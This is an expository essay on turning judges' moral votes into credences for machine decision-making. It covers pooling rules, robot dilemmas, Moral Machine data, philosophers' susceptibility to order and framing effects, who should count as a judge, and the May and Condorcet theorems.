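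Updating makes the panel's composition more important. Moving 20 of group A's seats to group C lowers the vote share from 0.56 to 0.48, but it lowers the updated credence from 0.92 to 0.31 on the same assumptions as before.

For the three judges with credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the rules give everything from a slight lean towards V to strong confidence in it:

| Rule | Credence in V |
|---|---|
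| Updating on their ballots, with $p = 0.55$ and an even prior | 0.55 |
| Linear pooling | 0.63 |
| Vote share | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.68 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.90 |

The choice can matter most when a view has few supporters but very high stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can go right and save a collapsed person, or go left and break into a room where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. They suppose that utilitarianism values going left at −1 and going right at −2, while deontology values them at −10,000 and −1,000. Even with a credence of 0.01 in deontology, going right has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at −11.98 compared with −100.99. They want to replace the sum with methods that a theory with so little support can't dominate, such as ranking options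 by a weighted median.

But the 0.01 depends on their definition of credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Suppose 100 independent judges, each right with probability 0.55, voted 99 to 1 for utilitarianism. With an even prior, the credence in deontology would be about three in a billion, well below the threshold of about one in 9,000 under which the robot should go left. So in this case the robot's choice of room depends on the pooling rule, even if everybody accepts the votes and the calculation.

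### Votes on theories and votes on cases

The example assumes that judges can vote directly on moral views. Philosophers can say whether they accept consequentialism, but many other people have never had to choose between theories. Someone who likes a theory in the abstract may also reject what it implies. An organiser can instead ask for verdicts on particular cases and infer the theories from the answers. People find verdicts easier to give, but several theories may fit the same verdict. A judge who wants a car to spare five pedestrians instead of one may care only about the number of deaths, or may think that each person has a claim to be saved and that five claims outweigh one.

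Szabo and Modgil add that people have usually never faced the dilemmas in such surveys, so they are unlikely to be confident in their answers. They may want to give some credence to several theories, and a forced choice between two options hides this.

Martinho and colleagues inferred their classes from choices about transport policy in a 2017 experiment. The 99 participants were roughly representative of Dutch people who regularly commute by car. Each person supported or opposed each of 16 proposed schemes, which gave 1,584 choices. The schemes covered every combination of raising or lowering the annual vehicle tax by €300, the daily commute by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

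The team assumed that a scheme's value to a person is the weighted sum of these four effects, and that people are more likely to support a scheme the more they value it. Nobody has to tell their latent class choice model who belongs to which class. It looks for the class sizes, and the weights for each class, that make the observed choices most likely:

$$P(a) = \sum_t P(t)\,P_t(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person picks option $a$, $P(t)$ is the size of class $t$, and $P_t(a)$ is the probability that a member of that class picks $a$. The team found three classes, whose shares serve as the credences and add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding:

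| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Financially-driven" | 0.14 | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| "Want-it-all's" | 0.65 | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| "Efficient" | 0.22 | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

A more negative number means that the class dislikes an increase more. In the first class, only the figure for tax was statistically significant.

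Martinho and colleagues chose three classes because more would have been too hard to interpret and the fit improved little after that, although models with four or more scored better on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity. A fourth class would have changed which views received any credence.

Martinho and colleagues then compared the three-class model with one that gives everyone the same weights. The two models ranked the 16 schemes identically, but they disagreed about which policy was better in 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs (1.7%). Martinho and colleagues take this as a hint that moral uncertainty matters in practice. The hint is modest, since the disagreements they plotted were between policies with nearly equal values.

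The class sizes can matter more than that comparison suggests. One scheme lowers taxes and travel times but causes more injuries and deaths, and another does the reverse. The two smaller classes prefer the first scheme, but the largest prefers the second, which wins by 1.88 to 0.48. Based on the published estimates, the second scheme would lose if the largest class had less than about 46% of the credence and the other two kept their relative sizes. The sample contained only car commuters, so people who walk or cycle to work had no vote, though the choice could affect their safety.

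It is also doubtful that all these credences are in moral views. The survey described the tax as applying to every car owner "including yourself", so a person could oppose an increase simply to save money. Martinho and colleagues don't match the classes to named moral theories, but they argue that the choices reveal something moral because the choices involve trade-offs between people's well-being. That seems fair for the weight on deaths, but the 0.14 looks more like the share of commuters who dislike vehicle tax than the probability that any moral view is right. Comparing values across classes is also a problem, because models of this kind measure value relative to the randomness in people's choices. A class that answers more consistently therefore gets larger numbers and more influence, even if its members care no more about the outcome.

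### Credences from the Moral Machine

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, started with a list of principles and scored people against it. They used the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas. The six principles were:

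- save the most lives, including animals;
- save the most human lives;
- save the most years of human life;
- sacrifice the car's passengers before pedestrians;
- sacrifice the passengers before pedestrians and, where that is impossible, don't swerve;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

A respondent's score for a principle was the percentage of her choices that clearly fitted it. The team used average scores to allot seats in an imaginary 100-member parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each principle got seats in proportion to its credence. They tried majority voting, letting the largest faction decide, and Borda voting, which scores options by how they fare against each rival. With only two options, a member under Borda voting gave each one 1, 0 or −1 points, so members could give both options 0 when their principle didn't apply to a case.

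Borda voting seemed to respect more of the six principles on average. But the number varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about 1, and Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to test whether Borda was significantly better. They concluded that the result depends heavily on how researchers formulate the principles, and that forming credences well remains "notoriously difficult". They thought work on voting systems moves on to a later step before solving that problem.

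The data distinguished only children, adults and seniors, so to count years of life the researchers assumed ages of 10, 35 and 60 and a lifespan of 85. One child therefore counted as much as three seniors. The researchers left out virtue ethics because they could not express it as a rule for the car, so the view of respondents who think in terms of character was not represented. The survey also left out the chance of surviving a crash.

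The credences also depend on how the researchers divide up the principles. A single choice can fit several principles, and saving the larger group of people often fits the first three. If someone's choices fit those three and one other principle equally well, the three together get 75% of her credence. If the researchers had listed the three as one principle, it would have received 50%, even though her moral judgements were the same.

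### When the questions are connected

An organiser who asks several related questions faces the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on each question produce an inconsistent set of answers. Suppose three judges agree that fishing for food is wrong if and only if fish feel pain and causing them pain for food is wrong.

| | Do fish feel pain? | Is causing fish pain for food wrong? | Is fishing for food wrong? |
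|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The organiser will therefore get an argument against fishing by asking about the premises, but permission to fish by asking about the conclusion.

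Using vote shares as credences avoids the contradiction. The credences are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are consistent because only one judge in three accepts both premises. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the contrast holds more generally. If a panel must settle each question separately and respect its members' unanimous agreement, the result is linear pooling for probabilities but dictatorship for yes-or-no judgements, meaning that one person's answers always prevail.

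An organiser who uses vote shares can still get the wrong credence in the conclusion if she asks only about the premises and treats them as independent. She will multiply 2/3 by 2/3 and get 0.44 instead of 0.33.

Updating on each question separately brings the dilemma back. If 99 judges are split equally among the three sets of answers above, then with an accuracy of 0.55 and an even prior on every question, the credence in each premise is about 0.999 and the credence in the conclusion is about 0.001. Yet anyone that sure of both premises should have a credence of at least 0.997 in the conclusion. A decision-maker could avoid this by updating once on each judge's full set of answers. Or she could pool credences in the basic claims first and let those constrain the rest, as Dietrich and List (2014) do in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. This second method requires deciding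 which claims are basic, which is often hard in ethics because people revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and vice versa.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

Limited computing power is one reason Szabo and Modgil give for adjusting a population's credences when a machine has to act, and an unforeseen situation is another. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, deserves less credence when an ambulance needs to reach an injured person. They use a separate set of credences for each option:

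$$c_x(t) = \alpha\, g(x,t)\, c(t)$$

The rule multiplies $c(t)$, the original credence in theory $t$, by $g(x,t)$, a number above 0 and up to 1 for how well the theory can assess option $x$ in the circumstances. A constant $\alpha$ then rescales the credences for that option to sum to 1. Suppose a robot has to choose between the insulin and the patient, and the population's credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin, the rule multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 and leaves deontology's unchanged, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. For saving the patient, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil also try a more cautious rule that replaces the product with the smaller of the factor and the original credence, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin after rescaling.

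Using different credences for different options can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. In Szabo and Modgil's example, the population has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level version, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. Under both theories, the value of the insulin depends on a doubtful forecast, so both credences are multiplied by 0.1 and return to 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. For the patient, a simple rule about saving lives is enough under the two-level theory, so only the credence in act utilitarianism is multiplied by 0.1.

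| | Credence used for the insulin | Value of saving the insulin | Credence used for the patient | Value of saving the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer saving the insulin, but the weighted sum favours the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that a shared preference can be violated like this whenever the adjustments can produce any credences for each option and the method of combining theories responds to their values as expected choiceworthiness does.

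They don't think this is a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. By their account, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they more often applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot's case, the value of the insulin depends mostly on the theory that gives low numbers, and the value of the patient depends mostly on the theory that gives high ones.

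The arithmetic is the same as in the Berkeley case, but the comparison doesn't justify the robot's choice. Men and women at Berkeley applied to different departments, so their overall admission rates reflected different mixes of applications. But whether act utilitarianism is true doesn't depend on which option the robot is considering. With any single set of credences in the two theories, saving the insulin scores exactly 1 higher, because it scores 1 higher under each theory.

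Szabo and Modgil could reply that the adjusted numbers measure how far to rely on a theory's assessment of an option, not how likely the theory is to be true. But then the weighted sum is no longer expected choiceworthiness, and it needs its own defence. They don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences in these ways. If the robot's doubts about the forecast instead lowered the value the two-level theory gives the insulin to below 3, that theory would favour the patient, and the robot would have no unanimous preference to override.

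## Who should be a judge

Giving some votes extra weight can help a group with few members on the panel, but it can't help a group with no members or a view that nobody on the panel holds. An organiser therefore has to decide who is eligible before choosing weights. The usual candidates are moral philosophers, ethics committees, the general public and the people the decision affects.

### Moral philosophers

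Philosophers have spent years on moral questions and know the standard objections to their own views. Their opinions are also easy to look up, thanks to the PhilPapers Survey. For its second edition, in autumn 2020, the organisers invited 7,685 people. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, these were the regular faculty of philosophy departments that grant a BA and have at least four members. Elsewhere they were philosophers in comparable departments who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Their answers on normative ethics were:

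| Answer | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several theories. Deontology is ahead of consequentialism in that column but behind it in the next. Consequentialism was also slightly ahead in the figures Takeshita and colleagues used. An organiser who wants credences has to decide whether a philosopher who endorses two theories counts fully for both, half for each or not at all. She also has to decide what to do with "other", because dropping it gives no credence to pluralism, the most common write-in answer.

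The organisers included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that enough respondents would know and that fitted a multiple-choice format, so respondents could vote for a Confucian or Buddhist ethic only by writing it in. The respondents included logicians and philosophers of physics as well as ethicists.

The organisers are more cautious about these figures than some who use them. They say philosophers' views might offer some guidance about the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it. But they think it is unclear whether it does, so they don't claim that the survey offers this guidance. About 26% of respondents also accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism, which roughly means denying that there are objective moral facts. These respondents would presumably not regard their own votes as evidence of such facts.

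### Are philosophers' verdicts more stable?

Researchers can check whether philosophers' answers change when something irrelevant does, even though nobody can mark those answers against a list of moral truths. If a person would give different verdicts on the same case depending on what she happened to read just before it, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of cases affected the moral judgements of philosophers and two comparison groups. In Switch, one of their trolley problem cases, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. Of the philosophers who saw a Push-type case first, 73% rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those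 who saw a Switch-type case first.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Some apparently chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

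A second experiment was a better test of whether expertise makes a difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Across both groups, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order effect was not significantly smaller among the philosophers.

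Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases swayed them just as much. Philosophers who said they already knew the cases, had a stable opinion about them or were experts on them were no less swayed than other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That shift is bigger than among the other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about the result.

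Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that was certain to save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when they were described by how many would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. An organiser who used the philosophers' vote shares as credences would have a credence of 0.79 or 0.32 that the gamble is right, depending only on the wording.

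In the second experiment, the order of the cases no longer made a clear difference to philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second. So philosophers' votes on theories may be steadier than their verdicts on cases, which would be good news for anyone taking credences from the PhilPapers Survey. But this is far from settled, because few participants were in conditions close to those of the first experiment, and philosophers' views on another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop.

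*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) reports a preregistered test of five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved, and others that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Over all five scenarios, though, framing significantly affected both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. Wiegmann has acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once.

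Some reported biases may not be real. Tobia et al. found that philosophers judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann also tested this effect and concluded that it is probably not real in either philosophers or non-philosophers. They think philosophers may be more resistant to some biases than to others, but that only experiments can show which.

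Defenders of expertise have several replies. The philosopher Regina Rini points out that if someone asked Peter Singer about his famous drowning child case, he would remember his answer and not work out a new one. So philosophers who are swayed by the order in which they see famous cases probably have no settled view of them, and this does no harm if they don't rely on such verdicts in their work. Philosophers who reported stable opinions were swayed just as much, but Rini doubts these reports because few professionals like to call their opinions unstable. Other defenders say that philosophers' skill lies in comparing a case with similar ones and with a theory, which a short questionnaire gives them no chance to do.

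These replies are a better defence of philosophers' considered judgements than of their answers to a questionnaire. If their skill shows only in long reflection, an organiser won't capture it by collecting quick verdicts. The experiments weaken the case for letting only philosophers vote, but they give no reason to exclude philosophers or to prefer the public, who were about as easily swayed.

### What philosophers might be experts in

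In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes strong from weak moral expertise. Strong Moral Experts know the correct moral position, or at least reliably believe it, and can draw the right conclusions from it. Weak Moral Experts know which positions are serious candidates and can work out what each implies, but they needn't know which is correct. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. A literary critic might be as likely as a philosopher to have found the correct position, and there is no reliable way to tell which of them has.

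Some evidence supports this division. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Mintz-Woo suggests that the biases found in philosophers affect their moral verdicts more than their ability to check an argument. There is also reason to expect strong expertise to be rare. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that people become experts by adjusting to accurate feedback, which people don't get on moral questions.

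*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* describes a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps develop it. But a profession's faith in its own training is weak evidence, and the respondents disagreed about what moral expertise consists of.

According to Mintz-Woo, David Archard argues that moral philosophy is built on common-sense morality. If so, philosophers can hardly claim to make moral judgements beyond the public's reach. Ben Cross's argument against deferring to philosophers is that when equally well-qualified philosophers disagree about a practical question, outsiders have no good reason to follow one over another. This argument is weaker where philosophers mostly agree, whereas Archard's would apply even if they all agreed.

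Neither argument rules out counting philosophers' votes. Disagreement is a serious problem for someone who wants to be told the answer, but less so for a decision-maker who only wants a credence. And even if philosophers start from common sense, they might refine it better than other people do. But Archard's argument suggests that the public starts from the same common sense, so an organiser would need another reason to leave them out.

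If philosophers are only weak experts, they may be more useful for drafting the options than for voting on them. They can point out that two of the views amount to the same thing, or that a popular view implies something its supporters would hate. Mintz-Woo similarly proposes that philosophers explain what each position implies and that members of the public then weigh the positions against their own values. That proposal, however, is about how individuals should form moral beliefs, not how to combine votes.

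On Mintz-Woo's account, the political philosopher Avner de Shalit wants philosophers to talk to random citizens, for instance on a bus about immigration, and to use what they hear in their own theorising. De Shalit thinks this would be more democratic and more creative. Mintz-Woo replies that social scientists are better at gathering opinions, and that many people reasonably have no worked-out moral commitments. He seems right about polling, but the bus could still be a good place to hear an argument that no philosopher had thought of, since even one unrepresentative passenger could supply it.

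### Ethics committees

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* opens with a transplant surgeon woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. A hospital ethics committee should do better, since its members can read the charts and hear each other's reasons. They may also know from earlier cases how such decisions turn out.

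According to *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, committee members rarely have time to read everything carefully, and meetings are often too short for everyone to explain their view. Some members listen more to certain colleagues than to others with equally good points, and the group may talk itself into agreement. An organiser who counts ten committee members as ten judges could be counting a persuasive chair's view several times.

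A committee's values may also differ from those of the people it serves. Most kidney exchanges choose between patients by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. But many survey respondents also want to consider how many dependents a patient has, whether she has a record of violent crime and whether her own misbehaviour caused the disease. The public may be wrong about this, but *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* argues that it still has some claim to be heard, because taxpayers fund public hospitals and may support them less if their values are ignored. These reasons of fairness and prudence would hold even if the committee were the better judge.

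Another problem arises if a committee's only ethicist votes for her favourite theory, since nobody else may be able to make the case for the other theories. Mintz-Woo thinks a lone philosopher on a policy commission might do better to lay out a range of moral positions and show where they agree. On a commission with several philosophers, each can reasonably argue for her own position.

### The public, filtered and unfiltered

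The general public has the broadest range of experience, and in a democracy its support helps make a policy legitimate. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) also argues that the public's moral intuitions can count as evidence. Moral theories rest partly on intuitions, so ignoring the public means relying on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds and lives may be unusual. An intuition also gains some support if people in very different cultures share it and no bias explains it.

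Some widely shared intuitions are terrible. Until fairly recently, large majorities believed that women should be subordinate to men. The full Moral Machine study, with more than 40 million data points, found that people prefer to spare more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but also people of high social status over those of low status. Savulescu and colleagues think it is obvious that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

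Their solution is to filter the public's preferences in two stages. First, policymakers remove or correct unreliable data. They check that answers don't depend on wording or order, that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample reflects the whole population. Then they compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and relevant principles and professional guidelines. They drop a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is, and have more confidence in one that several theories support.

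The Moral Machine respondents preferred, for example, to spare females over males. This conflicts with a Kantian approach that treats everyone equally, and with utilitarianism if sex makes no reliable difference to well-being. A contractualist who asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident would reject it too. But both utilitarians and contractualists support the preference for saving more lives. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where a widespread intuition fits some theories but conflicts with others.

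This is a sensible way to make policy, but the second stage is close to circular as a way to set credences in moral theories. If policymakers discard the votes that conflict with the established theories, the remaining votes can't count against those theories, and whoever decides which theories are established has most of the power. An organiser who wants the votes to test the theories should therefore stop after the first stage.

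In the first stage, Savulescu and colleagues want to check what people say against what they do. They note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who get the diagnosis do. That is a good reason to distrust the surveys as predictions of behaviour. But people often do things they believe are wrong, so their behaviour is not always a better guide to their moral beliefs than an honest answer.

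How the organiser handles faulty votes can also change the result. Suppose that 10 of the 56 judges who favoured V in the running example had misunderstood the policy. If the organiser throws out their ballots, V has 46 votes out of 90, or 0.51, and the policy still passes. If she explains the policy and asks them again, and eight of them switch to W, V has 48 votes out of 100 and the policy fails. Asking again is usually better, because the judges who misunderstood may not be a random sample of the panel.

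When there are too many people to ask again, we could try to use machine learning to predict what they would judge if they were informed, attentive and unbiased. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes this, taking the idea from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The method corrects people by standards they already accept, since nearly everyone agrees that moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance or prejudice. But somebody has to decide what counts as bias, and a prediction about perfectly impartial people is hard to check. A more modest version would inform a random sample, poll them again and apply the change in their judgements to everyone else.

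### The people affected

People who will live with a decision often know things about it that others get wrong. In research that Savulescu and colleagues mention, people deciding whom to save in an emergency always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Yet most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. So a panel with no disabled judges could vote for the wrong policy because of a factual mistake, whatever its moral views. Affected people also have a claim to a vote because they bear the consequences, and this claim matters if the votes carry authority.

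They also have the most to gain from a biased verdict. In a survey about driverless cars that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of respondents preferred cars that would save the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it would protect them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. The same people would probably vote differently as customers than as citizens. If two patients need the same kidney, a panel of just those two will probably split evenly, which won't help the hospital choose between them.

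An organiser can reduce the influence of self-interest by asking people about a general policy before they know how it will affect them. The affected group is also hard to define. A rule for allocating kidneys directly affects patients and donors, but it also affects their families, the taxpayers who fund the hospital and anyone whose kidneys might fail one day, which is nearly the whole public.

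### Those who cannot vote

Children, animals and future people can't fill in a ballot, and outsiders, such as people in other countries, usually don't get one. Leaving them out is a decision about who has standing, meaning whose views count. Seth Baum argued in 2020, and later with Slavkovik, that this decision is itself a moral one. The organiser can't settle it with a vote, because she would first have to decide who could vote.

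Being a judge is different from mattering morally. If V gives weight to animal suffering, the suffering a policy causes lowers its value under V whether or not animals have a vote. But animals have no influence over the credence in V. For example, only humans answered the PhilPapers Survey's question about whether humans may eat animals and animal products. Of the respondents, 48% thought it ordinarily permissible to eat both, 26.5% accepted animal products but not meat, and 18.4% rejected both.

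An organiser can appoint proxies to speak for those who can't. A vet can say whether an animal is in pain, and a parent can say what frightens a child. This testimony improves the estimate of how good or bad an option is under each moral view. But a proxy can't report an animal's opinion about whether V or W is true, because the animal has none. A proxy who votes for W on an animal's behalf is casting a second vote of her own. Proxies can also misread the interests they speak for. Non-disabled people misjudge what life is like for disabled people, who can at least correct them, whereas an animal can't correct its proxy.

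Future people are a harder case, because they will have moral opinions one day. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that future people may see our habit of putting humans before animals as a prejudice. If moral opinion tends to improve, their votes would be better evidence than ours. But a proxy voting for them would have to guess what they will think and judge that the change is an improvement, and her own moral views will probably influence both.

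The number of proxies is another moral choice, and counting the ballots more carefully won't help the organiser make it. In the running example, adding 13 judges who all voted for W on behalf of future people would lower V's share from 0.56 to just under 0.5, and the policy would fail. Giving every future person a seat could leave everyone now alive heavily outnumbered, while giving them no seats would leave them unrepresented.

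Children are easier to include, at least once they are old enough to understand the question, though any age limit will be somewhat arbitrary. An organiser looking for evidence about moral truth has little reason to exclude outsiders. If the votes are meant to give the result authority, citizens have a stronger claim to be judges, because they have to obey it. But that claim is weaker when a policy shifts a burden onto another country, since Savulescu and colleagues report that many people put compatriots before foreigners. Adult outsiders don't need a proxy, because the organiser can send them the same ballot.

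## Giving every judge an equal vote

The simplest way to weight the judges is to count each of them once. Some people defend this by saying that the judges deserve equal treatment. Others say that equal weights give the best estimate of the truth when nobody knows which judges are more reliable.

### Equal treatment and May's theorem

The fairness defence works best when the judges are settling a question on a community's behalf. Each of them then has the same standing, and a judge whose vote counted for half could reasonably complain. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed how much follows from this idea when there are only two options. He proved that majority rule, with a tie when the sides are level, is the only voting method that meets four conditions:

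- the method gives a result for every possible set of votes and abstentions;
- if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same (anonymity);
- if everyone switches sides, so does the result (neutrality);
- if an option is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

To prove this, suppose equal numbers vote for V and W, and V wins. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires W to win. But the ballots are the same as before, only cast by different people, so anonymity requires V to win again. These requirements conflict, so equal numbers must produce a tie. Now let people who had abstained vote for V, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, V wins after the first of these votes and after every later one. Any lead for V can arise in this way, so the larger side always wins.

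May's anonymity condition already requires counting judges equally, so his theorem doesn't show that we should. Someone who wants philosophers' votes to count double will reject that condition. Neutrality is also easy to doubt in ethics. A committee that requires a two-thirds majority to abandon its current policy violates neutrality, and so does a decision-maker who thought W much more plausible than V before anyone voted.

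The theorem also covers only which view wins, whereas a decision-maker calculating expected choiceworthiness needs a credence. A pooling rule that meets the matching conditions gives V a credence above 0.5 exactly when V has more votes than W, but the theorem doesn't determine how far above. On the 56–44 ballots, the vote share gives 0.56, and updating with an even prior and an accuracy of 0.55 gives 0.92. Both rules treat the judges equally, but if the policy is worth +10 under V and −15 under W, its expected value is −1 under the first rule and about +7.9 under the second. Treating the judges equally is therefore not enough to decide whether to adopt the policy.

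Fairness to the judges can also conflict with the interests of everyone else. If ten doctors disagree about how to treat a patient, and two of them have a much better record of treating her disease, she has no reason to want all ten opinions to count equally just to be fair to the other eight.

### When nobody knows who is more reliable

The epistemic defence of equal votes starts from the idea that the weight a decision-maker gives each vote depends on how accurate she thinks the judge is. If she thinks all the judges are equally accurate, she should weight their votes equally. She should do the same if she thinks some judges are better than others but has no idea which, because she has the same evidence about each of them, so it can't matter who cast which vote.

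This defence stops working once she learns something relevant. If she finds out that ten judges misread the question, she no longer has a reason to give their votes the same weight as the rest. The framing experiments described earlier give her some reason to weight philosophers and the public about equally, since order and wording swayed both groups. But resisting such effects is only one part of being reliable.

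Equal votes can do very well under the right conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic result in 1785. His jury theorem makes these assumptions:

- there are two answers, and one of them is correct;
- each judge has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and $p$ is above 0.5;
- the judges choose independently of each other;
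- the majority decides.

Under these assumptions, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and the probability that its majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. For an odd number of judges $n$, that probability is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. With 101 judges who are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.45, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding judges makes it less likely to be right.

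| Number of judges | $p$ = 0.45 | $p$ = 0.51 | $p$ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |

Large panels do well because the right answer's expected lead grows faster than the scatter around it. At $p = 0.55$, about 55.6 of 101 judges should get the answer right, give or take 5, so a slightly unlucky panel can fall below the 51 needed for a majority. With 1,001 judges, the expected number is about 551, give or take 16, and the panel would have to fall short of it by more than three times that margin for the majority to be wrong.

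The 84% is the credence for someone who knows only that most of the 101 judges favoured V. Someone who knows the count should use it. With an even prior, her credence in V should be only 0.55 if the vote was 51–50, but about 0.99 if it was 61–40. The 84% is an average over all the counts that might have come up, so an organiser who announces only the winner withholds useful evidence.

### Are moral judges better than chance?

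Condorcet's theorem gives us reason to trust the majority only if we already think the judges are better than a coin toss. That seems safe for some moral questions. Nearly everyone can tell that torturing a child for fun is wrong. But organisers usually consult a panel on questions where thoughtful people disagree, and there self-interest or a prejudice common to the whole society could make judges worse than chance.

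Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is before there is any evidence about the voters. He assumes that each voter's probability of being right is drawn independently from some distribution. He proves that if this distribution favours neither competence nor incompetence, so that its average is 0.5, there is zero probability that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The result holds even if a fixed share of the voters are infallible, because other voters must then be worse than chance to keep the average at 0.5.

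This is because the voters' individual advantages and disadvantages mostly cancel. The remainder grows only about as fast as the random scatter in the votes, so the right answer's lead never outgrows that scatter. If the voters' average probability of being right is even slightly above 0.5, the lead does outgrow the scatter, and the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one. If the average is below 0.5, the majority almost surely becomes certain to be wrong as the number of voters grows. Romaniega Sancho infers that anyone who invokes the theorem needs strong evidence that the voters are competent. He proposes giving more competent voters more weight.

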